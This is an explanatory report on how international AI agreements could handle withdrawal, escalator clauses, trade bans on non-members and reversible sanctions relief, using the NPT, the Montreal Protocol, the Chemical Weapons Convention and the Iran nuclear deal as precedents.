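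North Korea used the exit clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The clause requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

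As the NPT case shows, an AI treaty should say that a state that suspends its withdrawal notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave. The treaty should also cover what a departing state produced or acquired as a member, because North Korea left the NPT with plutonium it had produced while it was a party.

### Finke's plan for ending an AI agreement

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train an AI model, and that some weaker but still capable states have stayed out. The paper asks when the parties should raise the cap or end it. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, and gives the most weight to accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent:

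- Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether the dangers of AI have really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it.
- Sovereignty means that a state can still get out if its view of the risks changes. A state without a way out is more likely to cheat.
- Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition is met.
- Precedent means that the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

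Finke rates the main options as follows:

| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed expiry date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
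| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate criterion for relaxing limits, but nobody knows how to measure it well enough. Finke cites a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. Treaty limits tied to the first result would have been relaxed too early. A record free of incidents would also be easy to manipulate, since a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

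Finke therefore recommends keeping the cap in place for a first phase of five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, in which states agreed to do research first and settled the binding limits two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops too fast to leave it unrestricted in the meantime.

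The weak point comes after five years. If the agreement expires unless the parties extend it, a government that wants to resume training can refuse every proposal. Finke suggests that, if unanimity seems too unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. Keeping the cap in place until the parties agree on something else would also help, although governments might then be less willing to sign.

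During the five years, a party could withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which an outsider that was well behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The parties need to be free of the cap before the outsider can catch up. The fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12. Finke uses the shorter time. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

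If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because it let any party end it after 1936 on two years' notice, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

### An outsider's build-out, month by month

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much stricter. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. The draft lets a state withdraw over extraordinary events, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, under international supervision. If it tried to build superintelligence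 after leaving, other states could still act against it, by force if necessary.

The timeline below compares the two rules. It assumes that the outsider already has its chips, matches the fastest construction time on record and then trains for three months. It also assumes that a party detects the site after one month, gives notice immediately and already has its own data centre.

| Month | Outsider | Party under Finke's rule | Party under the draft treaty |
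|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts building | Obeys the cap | Obeys the cap |
| 1 | Builds | Gives notice | Gives notice |
| 2–3 | Builds | Obeys the cap | Starts to hand over or disable chips |
| 4 | Finishes the site and starts training | Obeys the cap | Continues the handover |
| 5 | Trains | Leaves and starts training | Continues the handover |
| 7 | Finishes its model | Trains | Continues the handover |
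| 8 | Can use its model | Finishes a comparable model | Continues the handover |
| 13 | Can have trained a second or third model | Can have trained a second model | Leaves without large clusters |

Under Finke's rule the party finishes one month after the outsider, because four months' notice is enough only if the party gives it on the day construction begins. If the outsider takes 12 months to build, it finishes in month 15 and the party is seven months ahead, which is about the average American lead over China by Finke's estimate. If the party notices the site only when training starts, the party finishes four months behind, so detecting the site quickly matters as much as the length of the notice period.

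A clause like Article 25 would work slightly better here, because the party could exceed the cap three months after giving notice, in month 4, and finish at the same time as the outsider. Article 25 also let every party exceed the limits three months after the first notice, whereas under an ordinary withdrawal clause each state has to give its own notice. If China left an AI agreement in month 5 and the United States had given notice a month after China did, the United States would have to obey the cap for a month longer than its main rival.

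Both calculations depend on a high cap. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip, the draft's unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them could therefore reach the limit in about a month, so even four months' notice would be far too long. An outsider could also put them in an existing building, so there might be no construction to detect.

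The two proposals differ mainly over whether it is worth racing an outsider. Finke wants the parties to be able to stay ahead, which makes sense if it is safer for them to build a powerful AI than for the outsider to. The book argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so a party would gain nothing by building one first. On that view, the parties should stop the outsider, and a departing state should not be able to take its chips and join the race.

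The draft's rule is consistent with its premise, but it would be hard to enforce. A government that has decided its supreme interests are at risk has little reason to spend a year dismantling its most valuable computers. It would be tempted to cheat instead of giving notice, as Finke's sovereignty criterion predicts. The threat of force would probably not deter either of the leading AI powers, since both have nuclear weapons.

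An agreement could instead have separate rules for an outsider's build-up and for withdrawal. An escalator clause could raise the cap for all parties when an outsider built more, while inspectors stayed in the data centres. A party that wanted to leave would face the longer notice period and have to hand over chips. Governments would have less need to leave, but each increase would allow them to train more dangerous models, and lowering the cap later would not remove those models.

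### Similar clauses in company frameworks

AI companies have written the same logic into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

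Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

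These clauses have no waiting period and no duty to consult, and the company that benefits from looser safeguards also decides whether the conditions are met. But OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival does set a minimum, whereas Article 25 of the naval treaty set no upper limit on how far a party could go. That minimum might do little in a group of competitors, because if every company could relax its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful one, that company would largely set the standard for the rest.

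A company can also rewrite its own framework at any time, so the clause is more a warning about the company's intentions than a legal permission. An AI treaty would have to override the clause. Otherwise, an American laboratory might cite a careless release by a company in a non-party state as a reason to drop safeguards the treaty required.

### What should count as evidence

In 1938 the governments guessed right about Japan but badly underestimated the size of its ships. The US Navy still did not know the Yamato's real size during the war. Weapons and Warfare says that the Navy's intelligence office assumed 45,000 tons, while NavWeaps gives an October 1942 estimate of 35,000. Even the higher figure was about 19,000 tons too low. So the parties had enough evidence to raise the limit, but not enough to set one that would match Japan's ships.

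A state's silence is also ambiguous, because the state may be hiding weakness rather than a buildup. Japan explained its silence in 1938 by saying that a weaker navy needs secrecy, which can be true. A country with a small AI programme might likewise refuse inspectors to keep its rivals from learning how far behind it was.

Training runs are even harder to confirm than battleships, which stay in a dock for years. A training run may last only a few months, inside a building that looks like any other data centre. If the clause required proof that an outsider had exceeded the cap, the proof would usually arrive after the outsider had finished training its model. If it required only a party's opinion, as in 1930, any party that wanted to exceed the cap could find a reason to do so.

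A better clause would depend on an outsider's capacity combined with its refusal to let anyone check. Chip shipments, power contracts and satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a site has. An inspectorate could ask the outsider to explain the site within a fixed time, as Britain did with its 15-day deadline. If the outsider refused, and the inspectorate found that the site could exceed the cap, the parties could raise their own limit.

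The increase could then depend on the outsider's estimated capacity rather than on what the largest party wanted to build. Suppose the cap was 10²⁶ FLOP and an outsider was estimated to have 100,000 H100 chips. Running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would rise to that figure. If the outsider actually had twice as many chips, the new cap would be half of what the outsider could do. The estimate would also miss better training methods, which might let an outsider overtake the parties without exceeding the cap.

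The agreement would also have to prevent parties from creating their own excuse to raise the cap. A company could build a large data centre in a friendly non-party state, and the company's home government could then cite that site as the reason. The 1936 treaty prevented the naval equivalent by also applying its limits to ships that a party's shipyards built for outsiders. An AI agreement could count data centres that a party's companies build or supply abroad against that party's limit.

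## Trade bans on non-members: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted in September 1987, puts pressure on non-parties by barring its parties from trading with them in the chemicals it controls. An escalator clause instead loosens the parties' own limits.

The first of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics, and halons, which put out fires. Both destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The negotiators feared that if only some states restricted these chemicals, factories would move to the others and sell their output back, a problem economists call leakage.

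### Article 4, step by step

The 1987 wording, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, started with the chemicals and moved on to goods. With later amendments, it gave the parties the following timetable for CFCs and halons:

| Date | What the parties had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Stop importing the chemicals from non-parties |
| By 1 January 1992 | List products that contain them |
| 1 January 1993 | Stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties |
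| 27 May 1993 | Stop importing the listed products from non-parties |
| By 1 January 1994 | Decide whether to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them |

The export rule was weaker at first, barring only developing-country parties from exporting to non-members. Rich parties could still do so, but from 1993 they would no longer have been able to subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). Each tonne sold to a non-member would have used up a tonne of the exporter's own allowance. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace this rule with an export ban for all parties.

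The product list covered refrigerators, air conditioners (including those in cars), aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The last step in the timetable was the hardest because it concerned goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, experts judged a ban on such goods impracticable and the parties never adopted one.

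Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, a non-member state could escape the bans if a meeting of the parties found, from data the state submitted, that it fully complied with the limits and with Article 4 itself. The parties applied the paragraph to Colombia in 1992, in a decision listed on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* page. Other non-members could claim an exemption if they declared their compliance and sent data by 31 March 1993, according to an official note from the Global Atmosphere Division. Paragraph 8 mentions only states, so it was doubtful whether Taiwan, which could not join, could use it. Taiwan phased out CFCs on the rich countries' schedule anyway, largely to protect its exports.

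Paragraph 9 of the amended text, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, treats a party that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

### Delayed deadlines and a fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to meet the limits and could increase their use in the meantime. In the 1987 text, the parties acknowledged that these countries would need money but did not specify who would pay.

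In London in June 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Rich countries had paid in more than $847 million by early 1999, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000). Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority in each group.

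This generosity could also reward a country for producing more. In 1996, China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The committee eventually refused such requests, and it ruled out payments for plants built after August 1995. DeSombre still worried that the large producers' growing output would let them demand more money to stop producing.

### Graded limits in the chemical weapons treaty

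The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, also restricts trade with non-parties, but it varies the restriction with the danger of the chemical and industry's need for it:

| Group of chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and others with almost no peaceful use | Banned from the start |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some industrial uses | Banned since April 2000 |
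| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before their companies lost customers. It also gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for the treaty. Their trade association warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

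The convention has no equivalent of paragraph 8, so a non-member cannot escape the bans by complying. Nearly every state has joined, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not. Their reasons mostly concern military security, and lost chemical sales are minor by comparison.

*Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd 2014) points out that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-parties. The waste treaty bars parties from trading waste with non-parties, but this ban can lose its force because parties may make separate agreements with them on terms similar to the treaty's. The United States, which has never ratified the treaty, has such agreements.

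### Whether the bans brought states in

Twenty-four countries took part in the 1987 agreement, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. When the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, it had about 30 parties. DeSombre counts 170 by September 1999, and the last UN member joined in 2009. The trade bans, the fund and better science all came while membership was growing fastest, so we cannot tell from the totals alone which mattered most.

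Barrett, an economist, considers the trade restrictions the main incentive. Many threats to cut off trade are not credible because they also hurt the country that makes them. The Protocol's parties had their own reason to carry out the threat, since restricting trade would keep CFC production from moving abroad. Barrett says they never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. This is slightly overstated, since the import ban legally applied to every state still outside the Protocol in 1990, though it probably did those states little economic harm before they joined.

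DeSombre gives more credit to the fund. A country that imported its CFCs would lose its supply if it didn't join, but China and India could make their own. If they had stayed out, they could also have supplied other outsiders and formed a rival trading bloc. Forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008.

The dates mostly support DeSombre on China and India. Neither joined before the import ban of 1990. China joined in June 1991, a year after the London meeting created the fund, and India followed in June 1992. Brazil is a weaker example. DeSombre says it joined in 1992 because of the fund, but Brazil joined the protocol in March 1990, before governments had agreed on the fund, and accepted the London amendment in 1992. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in February 1992, about 15 months before the product ban took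 effect, which fits Barrett's account better.

Another explanation is that the problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* credits reasonable substitutes, scientific agreement and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, and treats the trade rules as an additional help. But there were few good substitutes in 1987. The chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. Many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and they became competitive partly because the United States taxed CFCs. The tax on the most common types was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995.

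Industry's interests also explain why the leading producers supported the treaty. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face the same ones, and CFC makers were well placed to sell the replacements. Barrett accepts that these starting conditions were unusually favourable. They explain rich countries' support better than they explain why a poor country with its own CFC factories would join. The trade bans and the fund help explain why such countries did.

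### The tipping point

A simple model shows how the bans and the fund could work together. Suppose complying with a treaty costs a state *c*, net of any benefit it gets from its own compliance. If every other country refused to trade with it in the controlled goods, it would lose *L*. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, staying out costs it *s* × *L*. The state joins when *s* × *L* is greater than *c*, so members must account for more than *c* / *L* of the trade.

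Article 4 bars a new member from trading with outsiders, but this version assumes that it still can. Barrett's 2016 model accounts for the ban. Lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) set out the formulas. A new member gains trade with members but loses trade with the remaining outsiders, which is worth (1 − *s*) × *L*. Solving for *s* gives a required share of (1 + *c*/*L*)/2, which is always more than half. The numbers below are illustrative.

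| Cost of complying | Loss from total exclusion | Share needed, simple version | Share needed if joiners lose trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.5 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

The third row could be the state in the second row after a fund has paid 1.5 of its costs. The fund lowers the tipping point from 80% to 20% without changing the trade ban. A grace period also lowers the cost. This may be why the effects of the bans and the fund are so hard to separate in the historical record.

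Below the tipping point, each state prefers to stay out, even if all of them would be better off as members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, find in theory that when countries decide separately whether to link trade to supplying a global public good, the result is unreliable even in the best case. The Montreal Protocol avoided a slow start by setting a condition for entry into force. It could not take effect until at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and the first parties accounted for more than 80%. Similarly, the trade ban in a 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a newer group of refrigerants, starts in 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment, and more than 160 already have.

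The process can also reverse. Suppose the tipping point is 80%, members have 85% of the trade, and a member with 10% leaves. The remaining members have only 75%, so others now have a reason to leave too. No party has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. A party can do so on a year's notice once it has been subject to the main limits for four years, but it would then face the trade bans itself.

### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

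*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI outside military and intelligence work. A new International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, by checking that each had a regulator that enforced common minimum standards. Those standards might include licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

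Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, or to export advanced chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. To be certified, a state might have to write both bans into its own law. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to the others. With the bans already in law, a government would have to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

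The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls. It could suit Taiwan, because a jurisdiction does not have to be a recognised state. Taiwan already undergoes reviews of its money-laundering controls as a member of a regional group, under the name Chinese Taipei, but the UN's aviation body does not admit it.

For poorer countries, the organisation would offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf, and it or another body would share safe AI technology. A ten-year grace period like the one for CFCs would make little sense for AI, because a state could train many generations of models in that time. If the organisation paid states to limit their data centres, it would need a cut-off date like the fund's, or governments might build data centres in order to be paid to close them.

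No government has created the organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) still lists it as one proposal among many, and notes that many existing international efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A more recent proposal for an agreement among middle powers also includes trade measures. The closest measure in force is probably the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions for selling AI in the EU wherever the developer is based. But it applies to companies and their products, so a developer can comply even if its home government does nothing.

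### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit import and export bans and discrimination between members, but they make exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health if a government does not apply them arbitrarily. A state outside the Montreal Protocol had not agreed to give up its trade rights, so the parties would have needed those exceptions to justify a ban against it. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 would have helped them, because it let them treat an outsider according to its conduct rather than its membership. No state ever brought a WTO case against Article 4, and the question hardly mattered once every state had joined the protocol.

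A dispute over shrimp shows why such an exemption matters. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim of a US ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, but faulted the United States for applying the ban rigidly and unequally. They upheld it in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept other countries' programmes that protected turtles about as well as its own. An AI import ban would likewise be easier to defend if members accepted imports from any jurisdiction with equally effective rules, even if it had not joined the organisation.

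Trager and colleagues think their proposed bans would probably survive a WTO challenge. A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributed to it, how much the ban restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The ban's contribution and the availability of a milder measure would depend on the ban's design. An import ban that was easy to evade, for example, would contribute little to the goal.

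They also cite the exception for essential security interests, but its most relevant part applies only in wartime or another emergency in international relations. WTO panels have claimed the power to check whether such an emergency exists, though the United States disputes this. A panel's ruling might not settle the dispute, because the losing government can block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

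### Who would lose from a chip ban

Almost every country imports its most advanced AI chips. Britain, India, Brazil and the Gulf states have no factories that can make them, and the Netherlands supplies the essential machines but does not make the chips. These countries are in a similar position to those that imported their CFCs in 1990. In the model, the incentive to join depends on members' share of the chip trade, not on how many countries have joined. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands were all certified, members would control most of the supply, and an importer would have a strong reason to join even if few other states had.

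South Korea can make advanced processors as well as memory. The United States also has advanced factories but still depends on Taiwan for much of its supply. Both would lose heavily if they were cut off, but neither is a likely target because an export ban would hardly work without their participation.

China is in the position that it and India were in before the fund. It makes its own AI chips and could sell some to other non-members, though the chips are less advanced and it cannot make enough of them. American rules already keep many of the best chips from China, so a new ban would hurt it less than it would hurt a country that can buy them freely. Because China has frontier laboratories, it would also have to give up more than most states to comply. It could easily be in the last row of the table, where no number of members is enough to make a state join.

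Access to better chips could then serve as the reward that the fund provided. But Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because existing export controls also depend on other factors. China could therefore meet every standard and still be refused the chips. The reward would work only if the United States promised to allow chip exports to certified countries.

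### Downloadable models and the import ban

Customs officers had trouble stopping even CFCs, which come in heavy canisters. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal, or declared that a shipment was only passing through. DeSombre reports industry estimates that up to a fifth of the CFCs then in use came from the black market.

An import ban would be hard to enforce against downloadable models, which never pass through customs and can be retrained and renamed, making their origin hard to prove. It would also take little income from developers that give their models away. Members could still block paid access to models that run on servers in uncertified countries, because those services need customers, payments and often a local office. They could also stop large companies in their territory from using uncertified models, because these companies have more to lose from breaking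 the law than a single programmer does.

Banning goods made with the help of uncertified AI would be harder still, and resembles the one CFC ban that the parties gave up as impracticable. A car designed with an uncertified model looks the same as any other car, and software written with the model's help looks the same as other software.

Downloads also weaken the threat of cutting off exports to uncertified countries. If a company in a certified country publishes its model, an uncertified country gets it for free and has less reason to join. The 2023 proposal would have regulators control the export and unauthorised copying of model weights. To preserve the incentive to join, certified states would also have to stop their companies from publishing the most capable models.

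## Sanctions relief that can be reversed: the Iran nuclear deal

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans stopped applying to a state once it joined and accepted the limits. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal, most nuclear-related sanctions on Iran would end if it restricted its nuclear programme. But Western governments feared that Iran might cheat later, and that Russia or China would then veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed on a snapback procedure for restoring them, which Russia and China could not veto.

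Iran's sanctions relief depended on foreign banks and companies that had made no commitments, a problem snapback did not address. Most of the large ones left Iran after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

### An agreement and a resolution

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. The American ambassador told the Security Council that Iran would also give up two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium. In return, the UN and the EU would lift their nuclear sanctions, and the United States would stop penalising foreign firms for most business with Iran. American companies still could not trade most goods with Iran.

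The JCPOA was a political agreement. The text describes the commitments as voluntary measures, nobody signed it, and the US State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

The second layer was Security Council Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. It endorsed the JCPOA, ended the earlier UN sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps, and set out the snapback procedure. New Zealand's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said the vote gave the agreement international legal force and extended its obligations to the wider UN membership (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

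He was only partly right, because the Council used binding language in only some paragraphs. It "decides" that the old sanctions end but only "calls upon" members to support the JCPOA. In 2010 the Council had decided that Iran "shall not" work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, but in 2015 it only called upon Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry them. Iran kept testing missiles and therefore argued that it was breaking no obligation. Washington could likewise argue in 2018 that the Council had urged it to carry out the JCPOA but had not required it to stay in the deal.

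### When the Council can bind absent states

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council must first find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or communications. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other treaties, so a government cannot use a free-trade agreement as grounds for refusing to apply sanctions.

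The Council usually uses these powers against a particular country, but Resolution 1540 of April 2004 applies to all states. It forbids them to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to outlaw such activity at home and to control dangerous materials, including their export. These duties also bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that the Council should not legislate for the world, but voted in favour.

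The duties are broad, but enforcement is weak. Each government largely decides what counts as "appropriate effective" controls, and a committee reviews its reports but cannot punish it. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee had no chair in March 2026 because of the dispute over Iran.

### How snapback worked

Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

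1. Any state participating in the JCPOA could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Any Council member could then submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.
3. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopted the draft, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

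The Security Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so any permanent member, including the United States, Britain or France, could restore the sanctions on its own by vetoing the continuation. If the vote had been on whether to restore the sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

A participant was supposed to use the JCPOA's own dispute procedure before notifying the Council. A commission of the participants had 15 days to settle a complaint, their foreign ministers could take another 15, and the commission had five more days to consider an advisory opinion. With the Council's 30 days, the process took about 65 days unless the participants agreed to extend it.

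Iran stated in the JCPOA that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. Snapback was therefore likely to end the whole bargain. If nobody triggered snapback by 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 would expire, and the right to use snapback would expire with it.

### The companies that left

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. The UN sanctions stayed lifted, and the Europeans, Russia and China still supported the deal. But the United States restored its secondary sanctions in August and November, which forced foreign firms to choose between doing business in Iran and in the American market.

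The French oil company Total held just over half of a gas project in Iran worth almost $5 billion, but it had more to lose in the United States. It said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, that American investors held over 30% of its shares, and that it had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States. It left Iran in August 2018. Peugeot's owner, PSA, also suspended its business in Iran, where it had sold about 445,000 cars the year before. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft on order when the United States revoked its licences. Airbus needed these licences for its European aircraft because they contained enough American parts to require American permission.

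EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in April 2018 to less than half a million by mid-2019.

The EU tried to keep its companies in Iran with a blocking law from 1996, which it updated in August 2018. The law forbids European firms to obey the listed American sanctions and lets them sue for losses those sanctions cause. Firms feared American penalties much more. Germany could fine a firm up to €500,000 for obeying the sanctions, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A company could also say that it was leaving Iran for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder to claim by ruling that a firm must prove its reasons if the evidence suggests that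 it was obeying American sanctions. The court also told national judges to weigh the losses the firm would suffer if it stayed, which gave firms a new defence.

Even the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, declined to take an active role in Iran because it raised money on American markets.

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX. It was meant to offset Iran's debts to European exporters against European importers' debts to Iran, so that no money had to cross the border. It completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020 reportedly worth about €500,000. In 2017 the EU and Iran had traded that much about every 13 minutes. By the time INSTEX closed in 2023, ten European governments owned shares in it.

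Companies with little American business behaved differently. Iran's oil exports had recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024, and about 90% went to China, much of it to small private refineries that Washington found hard to threaten. A firm's dependence on the United States seems to have mattered more than its own government's policy.

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew. It began exceeding them in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021.

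### The failed American attempt of 2020

A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August the United States proposed extending it, but the Dominican Republic was the only other country to vote for the draft. Russia and China voted against, and 11 members abstained.

Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. He argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that nothing in the text removed it from the list. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members, including Britain and France, disagreed because the United States had announced in 2018 that it was ending its participation. Indonesia and then Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, declined to submit the draft that would have led to a vote. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions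 had returned, but almost every other government continued to act as if they had not. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Snapback needed no majority for the sanctions, but it did need other governments to accept that the notification was valid.

### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3), which had remained in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. In their letter, the E3 (2025) stressed that each country was acting individually as a participant, so an objection to one would not defeat the other two. They said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for more than nine "significant quantities", the agency's unit for roughly what one bomb requires. They added that this stockpile had no civilian justification and that inspectors could no longer account for it. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear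 sites that June.

The E3 chose this timing because the right to trigger snapback would expire in October, when Russia was also due to hold the Council's presidency. The E3 had offered to support an extension if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and returned to negotiations. Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months without those conditions.

Security Council Report (2025) recorded that on 8 September South Korea, as Council president, introduced the required draft to continue the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that on 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour and received four, so it failed without a veto. The Russian and Chinese extension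 failed by the same margin a week later. The old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on 28 September, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

### The legal dispute

The E3 relied on the wording of paragraph 11. Britain told the Council that the paragraph required only notification of an issue that a participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The text does not require the Council to decide whether that belief is correct, or the notifying state to prove it.

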